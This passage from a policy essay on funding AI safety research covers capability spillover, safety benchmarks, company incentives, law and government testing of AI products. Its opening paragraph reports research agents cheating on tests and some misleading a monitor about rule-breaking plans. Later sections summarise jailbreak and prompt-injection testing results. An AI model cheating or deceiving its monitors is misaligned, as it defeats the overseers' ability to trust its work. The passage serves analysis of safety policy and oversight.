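The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the monitor about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that the study reports came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the same model did the research, checked the code and reviewed the suspicious cases, and it may miss its own cheating.

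The bigger limit is that all ten failures already had tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that important parts of alignment research have no clear right answer and are hard for people to check. AI agents could then produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents noticed, and developers would wrongly believe that their next model was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind.

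If the results hold up, public money should fund fewer hours of routine trial and error and more good tests. This would leave more grant money for problems that nobody can yet score. Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards a single test did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere, so each failure needs several tests, at least one of them hidden. A public body is well placed to keep the hidden tests, because developers have an interest in doing well on them.

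The office-agent director could use automated research straight away, since hidden instructions are one of the ten failures. Before funding ten teams, she could spend a few thousand pounds on research agents and see how much of the problem remains. She would still need her independent attackers, because the agents in the study worked towards fixed tests.

She would also need people to read the results. An expert who spent half an hour on each of the study's 1,601 short papers would need about 20 weeks of full-time work. Agents can produce research much faster than a country can train people to judge it, so the shortage of experienced researchers may get worse as research gets cheaper.

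## Checking that safety money does not buy capability or replace company spending

A government can get less safety than it paid for even if it persuades good researchers to work on safety and uses AI agents for the routine experiments. Some of the work may make AI systems more capable as well as safer, and some may be work that AI companies were about to fund themselves.

### How safety research can raise capability

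The best-known case is training from human feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method and its first tests, on simulated robots and Atari games. People say which of two attempts they prefer, and the system learns to produce more of what they like. Collecting 5,000 judgements took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

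OpenAI's alignment team later used the method on GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but often ignored what users wanted. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings.
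3. The researchers trained the first model to give answers that the second one scored highly.

The new model was safer in some ways. When a task required it to use only the text it was given, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it was also a much better product. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so the training did more to please users than making the model over 100 times larger.

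OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion into AI, mostly because of RLHF. A researcher who had helped develop the method replied that the convenient chat format mattered more and that other people would soon have used RLHF anyway. The researcher guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

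Another commenter argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, the alignment researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they were responsible for speeding up AI. The researcher answered that doing something sooner, and differently, can have value, which has to be weighed against the harm. That seems right, but as the commenter noticed, the less likely a piece of research was to happen anyway, the more its side effects can be attributed to the people who did it.

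Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* counts alignment algorithms among investments that were "doubtfully net-positive for safety at best". This is probably too harsh on training with human feedback, because researchers could hardly have studied its failures before someone built it. Still, sincere safety research achieved what it set out to do and also gave a company a more capable product to sell.

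### The Safetywashing study

A funder who sees a safety score rise may be seeing a gain in general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term for presenting such a gain as safety progress. They measured how closely common safety benchmarks (standard tests) follow general capability.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined these into one capability score for each model:

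Capability score of model i = Σ w(j) × z(i, j)

Here z(i, j) is model i's score on benchmark j, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread, and w(j) is the benchmark's weight. Ren and colleagues chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The resulting weighted score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' benchmark scores.

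They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 100 per cent, unrelated ones about zero, and exactly opposite ones −100 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

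| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising stronger models | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
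| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round a model's safety training | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the first four rows look much like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues found high correlations with capability for about half of the safety benchmarks they studied, and a company could improve its scores on those by training a larger model. The last two rows are problems that get worse as models improve.

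The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration in chat models had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, but a 20 per cent correlation when measured by a metric that isolates calibration.

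Ren and colleagues think some researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grant-makers, though they don't estimate how many. They recommend that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

These correlations show how safety scores change as models become more capable. They can't show whether a particular safety method makes a model more capable, which was the worry about human feedback. Research on a safety property can still be worthwhile when its scores correlate highly with capability. Making a model more truthful without improving its mathematics is a real safety gain, even on TruthfulQA. Testing the same model before and after applying a method would show whether it improves safety, capability or both. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow this practice voluntarily, because similar norms have been weak, but a funder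 can require it in a contract.

### Replies and later work

The study's findings depend on the models tested. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, a reader pointed out that the more capable models may also be newer and have had more safety training. Capability and safety scores could then rise together without either causing the other, and someone could lower a correlation by choosing the right models. adamk, one of the study's authors, agreed that the figures might not hold for later models and called them a starting point for working out which safety problems will persist. Another reader noted that a correlation ignores the size of the differences between models. If the best and worst models are only a point apart on a benchmark, no company can use it to advertise a big advance.

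The summary advises researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible for a public funder, and ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition for much the same reason. Relying on a benchmark that doesn't measure the problem is dangerous, though. With TruthfulQA, for example, a model that can answer the questions correctly may still deceive its developer.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether a recorded series of actions was unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's usual metric, and five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that. The link between R-Judge scores and capability also depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally,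 correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16.

Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Chance alone can easily produce a result like the first. If two rankings are unrelated, their correlation will typically be about 0.4 in either direction with seven models, and about 0.2 with the 26 that Ren and colleagues used.

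A safety benchmark can be independent of capability and still measure harm poorly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In their example, a model refused 98 per cent of requests about self-harm and 85 per cent of requests for sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also far more common, so the formula implies that the model answers about 800 times as many of them. (The figure they print for sexual content is smaller than the formula gives.) A funder that paid for each percentage point of improvement in refusal rates would value a point in either category equally.

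### Safeguarded AI as a live case

Safeguarded AI may also make models more capable, as research on human feedback did. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on. The programme will release its tools as open source, and he expects companies to use them to make models better at formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win", because models better at proofs will also make the tools more useful.

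The best argument on his side is that training with a proof checker might give companies models that write sound code instead of code that only looks sound. Dalrymple points out that a proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. A world with more verified software would also be harder to attack.

On the other hand, skill at proofs may well carry over to general mathematics and programming, abilities that companies already work hard to improve in their models. ARIA also can't limit the tools to careful developers, because they are released as open source. And a model could become very good at proofs without becoming any more honest about whether it has proved the right thing.

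Open release is probably right, because engineers won't rely on security tools they can't inspect. But ARIA could release the tools first and hold back the large collections of example problems, which would be most useful for training, until it has tested how they affect a model. This would give only partial protection, since a company could use the tools to make its own examples. ARIA would at least learn from the test whether its money had mostly improved models' ability to write proofs or their capabilities in general.

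### Speeding up the protective technologies

A safety programme can allow some capability gains if it advances protection more than danger. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) explore this idea in *Differential technology development*, building on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier proposal in *Superintelligence*. They propose that governments and other funders try to change the order in which technologies arrive. A funder might delay a technology that increases a risk, or bring forward one that defends against that risk, makes the risky technology safer or replaces it. Their example of a technology to bring forward is low-emission energy.

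The idea has a long history. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities in the hope of making aggression impractical.

A safety budget should be judged by its effect on the gap between the date a safety method is ready and the date the danger it addresses arrives. If a programme brings a good method for monitoring AI agents forward by 24 months but also brings dangerous agents forward by one month, people gain a net 23 months of protection.

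The main objection is that nobody can predict these effects well enough. Sandbrink and colleagues accept that their approach works only if people can foresee a technology's impact and change its timing, and conclude that both are "sometimes viable". But well-informed people still disagree about the impact of human feedback, for example, years later. Some protective technologies also depend on dangerous ones. Slowing general-purpose models, for instance, would have delayed the AI-written proofs that Safeguarded AI now relies on.

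*Safety isn't safety without a social model* adds that judging whether purely technical research will help people requires some idea of who will use it and how. A monitor that catches disobedient agents could protect the public or let a reckless company release agents sooner. The objection is weakest for narrow defences, such as a better way to detect a new virus, which will probably help defenders more than attackers. That is much harder to predict for a better training method.

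### Does public research money replace private money?

If companies respond to a public safety programme by cutting their own safety work, the programme partly pays for work they were already doing. Economists have studied whether public funding for research in general replaces private spending. The effect is hard to measure because governments often support industries that are already growing, so public and private spending can rise together even if neither affects the other.

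Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this by studying defence research spending. Defence budgets change largely for military and political reasons, as they did after the attacks of 2001, and some industries receive much more than others. They predicted how much defence research money each industry would get, then used changes in that prediction to isolate the part of public spending that had little to do with the industry's own prospects. Their data covered industries across the OECD countries and individual firms in France.

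In both sets of data, Moretti and colleagues found that public research spending crowded in private spending. When public research spending in an industry or firm rose by 10 per cent, private research spending there rose by an average of 5 to 6 per cent. Private research in the same industry in other countries also rose, and the extra private research raised productivity. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because ITIF (2019), an American think tank, gave it as 4.3 per cent in its summary of the study when it first appeared. The final version appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

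In an industry with £100 million of public research and £200 million of private research, an extra £10 million from the government (10 per cent) would lead firms to spend about £11 million more (5.5 per cent). Applying the same percentages to AI gives an absurd result. If the four largest companies put a tenth of their planned capital spending into research, a 10 per cent rise in AISI's budget, about $8 million, would lead them to spend another $4 billion.

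There are better reasons to doubt that the finding applies to a few very rich AI firms. Defence contractors can expect the government to buy what they invent, but governments rarely buy AI safety methods. Public money may also help ordinary firms pay for equipment and staff they could not otherwise afford, but Google does not need that help. And if the number of safety researchers is nearly fixed for a few years, a government that hires 50 of them has taken some from companies, even if the companies do not cut their budgets.

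The study also measured all private research in an industry. Economists usually welcome a rise in this, but a safety funder might not. If a public programme on AI agents led companies to spend more on agents, and most of the new money went on making them more capable, the programme would have crowded in the wrong kind of research.

Moretti and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that public money does not always replace private money, but we cannot reliably infer from it whether public funding would raise or lower AI companies' safety spending, or by how much.

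### What companies pay for already

Without better figures, a funder has to reason from what companies stand to gain, so the judgements in the table rest on incentives rather than companies' accounts. In 2023, Science's *AI safety on whose terms?* described companies that were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. A company can therefore spend heavily on one kind of safety and too little on another.

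| Work | Companies' reason to fund it | What public money would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and not invent facts | Strong, because customers notice | Very little |
| Making a company's own agents resist hidden instructions | Strong, because a successful attack is expensive | Some, mainly methods that every developer can use |
| Automated repair of well-known failures | Strong, because it is cheap and the company has the models | Some, mainly outside checks |
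| Attempts by outsiders to show that a safety method fails | Weak, because a bad result can delay a launch | A great deal |
| Hidden tests that work for every developer | Weak, because rivals benefit equally | A great deal |
| Failures that occur when agents from different companies interact | Weak, because no single company is responsible | A great deal |

The office-agent programme falls mostly in the second row. Its director chose hidden instructions because she could measure them, but companies that sell office agents can measure them too and have strong reasons to fix them. The programme's independent attackers and hidden tests are easier to justify than its new training methods.

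### Estimating the net effect

A funder can combine side effects and company responses in one rough formula:

N = G × q × (1 + r) × (1 − k)

N is the net additional safety work, in pounds. G is the public budget, and q is the share of it spent on safety research, excluding administration and work that turns out not to be about safety. The company response, r, is the change in companies' own safety spending for each pound of public safety research. If they cut 30p, r is −0.3, and if they add 20p, it is +0.2. The side effect, k, is the amount of safety work needed to offset the extra capability that comes with each additional pound of safety research.

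The last two terms are multiplied because of the dilemma about human feedback. If companies would have done all the work anyway, r is −1 and the programme causes neither the benefits nor the side effects. If k is more than 1, the research does more harm than good, and the result gets worse as the share of work that companies would not have done anyway increases.

If 80 per cent of a £50 million programme pays for safety research, that is £40 million. If companies cut their own safety spending by 30p for each pound of this, the programme adds £28 million of work. If the side effect cancels a fifth of that, £22.4 million remains. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, all of which are invented.

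| Case | q | r | k | Net additional safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies add money and side effects are small | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.05 | £51.3 million |
| Central case | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | £22.4 million |
| Companies would have done most of it | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.5 | £4.5 million |
| Side effects outweigh the benefit | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −£8.4 million |

This range is too wide to justify quoting a single figure for a whole programme, but the formula is more useful for comparing projects. Suppose the office-agent director has £10 million to spend, all of which would go on research. Funding new training methods, with a company response of −0.7 and a side effect of 0.3, would yield £2.1 million of net additional work. Funding attackers and hidden tests, with no company response and a side effect of 0.05, would yield £9.5 million. Her guesses would have to be badly wrong for the training methods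 to come out ahead.

The estimate of r can account for timing. If companies would have done the work two years later, and the result will be useful for four years from now, about half of its value is additional and r is about −0.5. There is no good way to measure k. The two sides in the argument about human feedback would probably disagree about whether k is above or below 1. A director could ask several people with different views to estimate k separately, and avoid projects for which some give a figure above 1.

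### Checks to write into a call or contract

A funder has the most influence before it signs anything. These checks would catch many of the problems at modest cost:

1. The call asks applicants to name the companies with the most reason to do the work and to explain why they are not doing it. "It would help our competitors as much as us" is a good reason. "Nobody has thought of it" is a weak one in a field that moves this fast.
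2. A company that joins a project states beforehand what it plans to spend on similar work without the programme, then reports what it spent each year. It may understate its plans, but if it closes its own team after the award, it will have to explain why.
3. The team tests the same model before and after its work, for both safety and general capability, using tests that the funder chose in advance. If both scores rise by similar amounts, the team has to show that the safety gain is more than a by-product.
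4. Anyone who builds a safety benchmark reports its correlation with capability on at least 25 models from several developers. The funder picks the models. The team also reports the score for giving the same answer every time, which would have exposed the weakness in R-Judge.
5. If the results could help to train stronger models, the team and the funder agree what to publish and when. The contract should set a short time limit, such as 30 days, and assume publication unless there is a specific danger. Otherwise an official could use the clause to bury an embarrassing finding.
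6. The director can redirect the remaining money if a company releases something equivalent.

The checks should be proportionate to the grant. A short answer to the first question is enough for a £50,000 theoretical project, while a £5 million project that trains models should have to satisfy all six.

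## Getting AI developers to use the results

A project can pass all six of these checks and still change nothing, because the companies that build frontier AI don't have to use its results. Research agencies had trouble getting their results used long before AI, even in fields where the likely users were keener.

### The missing customer

DARPA and ARPA-E take a technology as far as a prototype or a small demonstration, and neither can make anyone adopt it. DARPA can often count on the armed forces to buy the first products. Bonvillian and Van Atta, in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, point out that ARPA-E has no such buyer inside the Department of Energy. ARPA-E has a team that helps researchers plan how to reach the market, and the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) treats this preparation as a key part of the agency's mission. But according to Azoulay and colleagues, the National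 Academies committee wanted ARPA-E to rethink the team's work.

Even a military customer may need pressure to take over a research programme. DARPA's early missile-defence programme moved to the Army only after a senior Defense Department official intervened, and staff from the programme moved with it.

In AI safety, the possible customers are a few companies, and much of the benefit goes to people who never buy their products. A company will willingly adopt a safety method only if it expects to gain more than it spends:

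b + r + (q × f) > c

Here b is what the company saves by having a safer product, r is the extra profit from buyers who insist on the method, f is the penalty for not using it, q is the chance of paying that penalty, and c is the full cost of using the method, including any launch delay.

Suppose a method costs a company $30 million, saves it $10 million in accidents and complaints, and spares everyone else $100 million of harm. Adopting it would leave the world $80 million better off, but the company would lose $20 million. Getting the company to use the method requires closing that gap by raising r, q or f or lowering c.

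A company that adopted Safeguarded AI's gatekeeper, which required proofs of safety, could have lost customers to rivals that had not adopted it and offered faster, cheaper products. The original plan therefore depended on wide international agreement, but by May 2026 Ammann no longer relied on such agreement.

She now looks for users who need less persuading, in ways that don't require a frontier developer to delay a model. The programme's teams will build verified systems for real organisations, and others can build on its open toolkit. Its demonstrations may also change what engineers and standards bodies think is possible.

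Ammann has yet to settle who will maintain the toolkit after the programme ends in 2027. She also has to get verified systems into everyday use without weakening people's reasons to trust the proofs. Teams working on applications may keep some of their work proprietary, because a company with something to sell has a reason to find users. That seems a fair compromise, although a small water company may not be able to afford the resulting products.

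### Buying the safer product

A government can become the missing customer. DARPA did this for computer workstations when its chip designers outgrew their design tools. It paid universities to develop better ones, and two of the resulting machines, both from Stanford, became the Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics workstations. DARPA urged the developers to sell them and helped its other chip researchers acquire them. Those researchers then designed better chips, which went into more powerful workstations. This account comes from Bonvillian and Van Atta, who admire DARPA. Engineers outside government also wanted the machines, so the purchases may have sped up a success that was coming anyway.

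Governments are small customers for frontier AI. A company with a 20% profit margin would need $100 million of government contracts to close the $20 million gap, and it would have to believe it would lose all of them if it refused to use the safety method. One ministry rarely has that much to offer, but several governments might if they used the same contract terms. They should also require the safety method in the product that everyone buys. Otherwise the company can make a separate version for governments and leave the public with the old one.

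An advance purchase commitment is a promise, made before a product is available, to pay for it. The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to get the vaccine to children in poor countries. Manufacturers that joined agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors' fund paid them another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses.

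The target was 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer's share of the fund matched the share of the target it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15 per cent of the target, so each could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. The fund paid this money only as doses were delivered, at $3.50 a dose, which covered roughly the first 64 million of the 300 million doses each company would supply.

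Well over 100 million children have since had the vaccine. But both companies had almost finished developing their vaccines by 2009, so the money probably did more to expand production and hold down the price than to encourage invention. Nobody knows how soon the vaccine would have reached poor countries without it.

The British government has already applied the idea to AI, though not to safety. In November 2025 it promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for British AI chips that perform well enough. The office-agent director could propose a similar scheme, in which the government offers $20 a year for each of a million public employees, to be shared among developers whose agents pass her hidden tests. If one developer passed, it would earn $20 million in the first year and close the gap. If four passed and shared the users equally, each would earn $5 million a year and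 need four years to close it. Unlike a prize, the money would go only to developers whose agents people used.

### Agreeing on a standard

A technical standard can create demand without a large budget. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new way to encrypt data. It published the 15 acceptable designs it received, and the competing teams spent years trying to break one another's. NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it a federal standard in 2001. American agencies had to use approved encryption for sensitive data, so their suppliers had to offer it. Companies around the world also adopted the standard, partly because so many experts had failed to break it.

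*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company policies, describes standards for managing AI risk as still new. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI for testing but objected that its tests differed from those of its American counterpart, CAISI. The complaint is reasonable, since preparing for two sets of tests costs more than preparing for one, but a company that had done badly on either set would also have a motive to make it.

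A standard for AI would go out of date much faster than one for encryption. The 2001 encryption method is still in use, but a published test for hidden instructions could become too easy within a year. A standards body would do better to standardise the procedure, such as who attacks the agent, for how long and with what access, and let evaluators change the attacks.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the main laws. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must test them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by deliberately attacking them. They must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice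 to help show that they comply. Under the code, outside evaluators should also test these models, with exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they take account of recognised standards and use outside assessors. The law doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier bill would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

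None of these three laws names a method that public research has produced. The European law comes closest, because its "state of the art" standard can change without a new vote. If a publicly funded test becomes clearly better than the ones companies use, developers will find it harder to defend the older tests. But this still depends on officials in Brussels knowing the research and being willing to challenge a large company.

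The penalties also differ greatly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, so even a certain fine for one violation would be at most a twentieth of the $20 million gap. The EU's limit is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in sales could owe €300 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of €30 million, which is more than the gap. A company should not expect the full fine for a first offence, however, and it would face a penalty under either law only if it broke a duty.

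Some evidence suggests that the California act affects what developers publish. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with the act. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts 12 developers that had published frameworks before the act took effect, so many would probably have written one anyway. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, which summarises an international scientific report on AI safety, adds that companies have implemented their frameworks unevenly and that outsiders find implementation hard to check.

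Compulsory audits could help get developers to use the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information judge a company's systems and practices against standards and check whether its safety claims are true. Auditors would need good tests, which a public programme could supply. An audit law would therefore create customers for safety research besides the developers.

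### Letting government testers in

Developers also use government AI safety work when they ask for it. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary agreements with AISI and CAISI, and on 12 September 2025 both companies described what the testers had found.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them with an attack on the AI model to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

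AISI spent several months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had versions of the models with some of the usual restrictions removed, and it could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and in response OpenAI changed its products, corrected the way it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. Some of the flaws AISI reported would have been much harder to find without this access, so ordinary attackers pose less danger than the number of reports suggests.

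Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of the filters that block dangerous requests. After one attack, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness rather than just block that attack.

Agreements like these give the company expert testing and let it learn of weaknesses before criminals do, while government testers get to study systems they otherwise could not. But the company decides how much access the testers get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers let outside evaluators work inside the company continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work. The two sides would agree the terms beforehand, so a developer could not easily reduce access after an unwelcome finding. Someone at the company would also be responsible for responding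 to the evaluators' findings. AISI's reports to OpenAI led to changes partly because engineers on both sides were already talking every week.

### How good is the evidence?

The table gives a grade for each of the best-documented cases. None of the repairs has "independent confirmation", which would mean that someone other than the company and the public body had checked the change.

| Public work | What changed | Who reports the change | Grade |
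|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day | OpenAI | Company statement |
| AISI's tests of biological safeguards | OpenAI changed products, enforcement and filters | OpenAI, with general support from AISI | Company and government statements |
| Tests of Anthropic's filters | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Anthropic, with general support from AISI | Company and government statements |
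| Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models | Apollo Research replaced its own software | Apollo Research and AISI | User and government statements, but the user is an evaluator |
| AgentHarm, a test partly built by AISI | xAI used it and published the scores | xAI's own documents | Direct evidence of use, but not of a repair |

The government statements are less specific than the companies'. Beaumont (2025), the director of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and helped to get some of them fixed. AISI also welcomed the two companies' accounts when they were published. It would have had good reason to object if the companies had invented the fixes, so the main facts are probably right, but all three organisations benefit from a story of successful cooperation.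 CyberScoop's coverage relayed what the companies had written, so it provides no further check.

The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure of uptake. Beaumont reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 in AI agents, but does not say how many were fixed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the strength of safeguards instead. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. The developers' own work may account for most of this improvement, and AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

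Inspect clearly has users. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it switched after a three-month trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and that the software has more than 240 contributors. The Institute said in 2024 that contributors included frontier developers. But the users it names are evaluators, and a company engineer contributing code is weak evidence that the company bases any release decision on the results.

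xAI adopted a public test, AgentHarm, but reported a worse result for a later model than for an earlier one. Researchers at Gray Swan, AISI and several universities built the test to measure whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, such as fraud. According to *AgentHarm* (2024), they kept 30 per cent of the tasks private so that developers could not train on them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model complied with 14 per cent of the harmful requests in one mode and 4 per cent in another. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the later model complied with 30 per cent.

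The same two documents report a test of hidden instructions, the problem that the office-agent director wants to solve. The attacks succeeded 5 per cent and 1 per cent of the time against the two modes of the earlier model, and 33 per cent of the time against the later one. xAI may have changed how it ran the tests, so the comparison is uncertain. Still, 30 and 33 per cent are poor results on their own, and xAI released the model anyway. The public test had revealed the weakness, but nothing obliged xAI to fix it before release. The company said it would explore further protections, such as monitoring the model during use.

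All of these cases come from testing or testing tools. The Alignment Project awarded its grants only in early 2026, so it is too soon to expect a developer to have changed its training because of them. Such a change will also be harder to trace to public funding than a fix made the day after a government report, because a new training method may draw on 50 papers, only two of which had public funding.

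### Does research achieve anything without regulation?

A government can usefully pay for safety methods before it is ready to require them. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day, although no law made it do so. But that fix was presumably cheap, and leaving the flaws alone could have embarrassed the company badly, so in the formula c was small and b was large. For the gatekeeper, c was large and b was small, and voluntary adoption failed. Research without regulation can therefore achieve a good deal where safety is cheap or customers notice its absence, but probably not much where safety delays a launch.

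The opposite view is that rules would make companies pay for the research themselves, so the public wouldn't have to. US car emissions law is a precedent for this view also. In 1970 Congress required car makers to cut some exhaust gases from new cars by about 90 per cent within five years, although the industry didn't yet have a practical way to do it. The companies won some extra time, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

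That law worked largely because an inspector could measure what came out of an exhaust pipe. Nobody can yet measure deception in a frontier model nearly as well. If a law required models to be honest today, companies would mostly respond with documents saying that theirs were. This is the strongest reason to fund research before regulating. It is also a reason to fund work on tests ahead of work on remedies, since companies can find many of the remedies at their own expense once a regulator has a reliable test.

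Waiting for perfect tests would also be a mistake, because researchers have less reason to build a test that nobody plans to use. The OECD argues that a mission should start with how people will use its results. In Austria, a research official and an official from the ministry responsible for the problem jointly chair the group for each of the five EU missions. Before publishing her call, the office-agent director could similarly ask a purchasing official and a regulator what evidence they would need to refuse an unsafe agent. If neither can imagine refusing one, she should expect companies to use only the results that cost them little to adopt.

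## Assessing whether the programme worked

Even if two AI companies adopt a method from the office-agent programme, the minister who funded the programme will want to know whether the money was well spent. The companies might have found the method themselves a year later, or the same budget might have done more good elsewhere.

### Why a good programme can produce nothing

Most of the value of research comes from a few projects. Azoulay and colleagues point out that one success can therefore justify many failures, which makes it hard to judge an agency by its record.

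Take a programme of 30 projects, each with a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough. The chance that none of them succeeds is:

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

If each project costs £2 million and a breakthrough is worth £1 billion to the public, the programme costs £60 million and has an expected benefit of £600 million. That is an excellent investment, but there is a 55 per cent chance that it will produce no breakthrough.

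A worse programme, whose projects each have a 1 per cent chance, will produce no breakthrough 74 per cent of the time. If the minister initially thinks the programme is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, and it produces no breakthrough, there is still a 42 per cent chance that it was the better one. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, the better agency would need to fund about 150 projects, or five programmes of this size. These figures hold only if the projects succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same idea, they will tend to fail together, and one programme's record will be even weaker evidence of its quality.

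Breakthroughs also take time to recognise. DARPA's reputation owes much to the internet and satellite navigation, which people came to value long after the agency funded the early work. ARPA-E, first funded in 2009, had nothing comparable to show when Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018. They conclude that politicians have to decide whether to renew an agency before anyone can measure how often it finds a one-in-a-thousand idea.

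Agencies therefore tend to judge programmes by what they can see sooner, such as papers, patents and good management. The National Academies committee that reviewed ARPA-E called measures of innovation "inherently noisy". The committee praised several of ARPA-E's features, including the freedom it gives its directors, but added that an agency could have all of them and still fail.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, so an assessor has to compare what it funded with something similar that it did not fund. How much to trust the result depends mostly on how good that comparison is.

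### ARPA-E and similar awards

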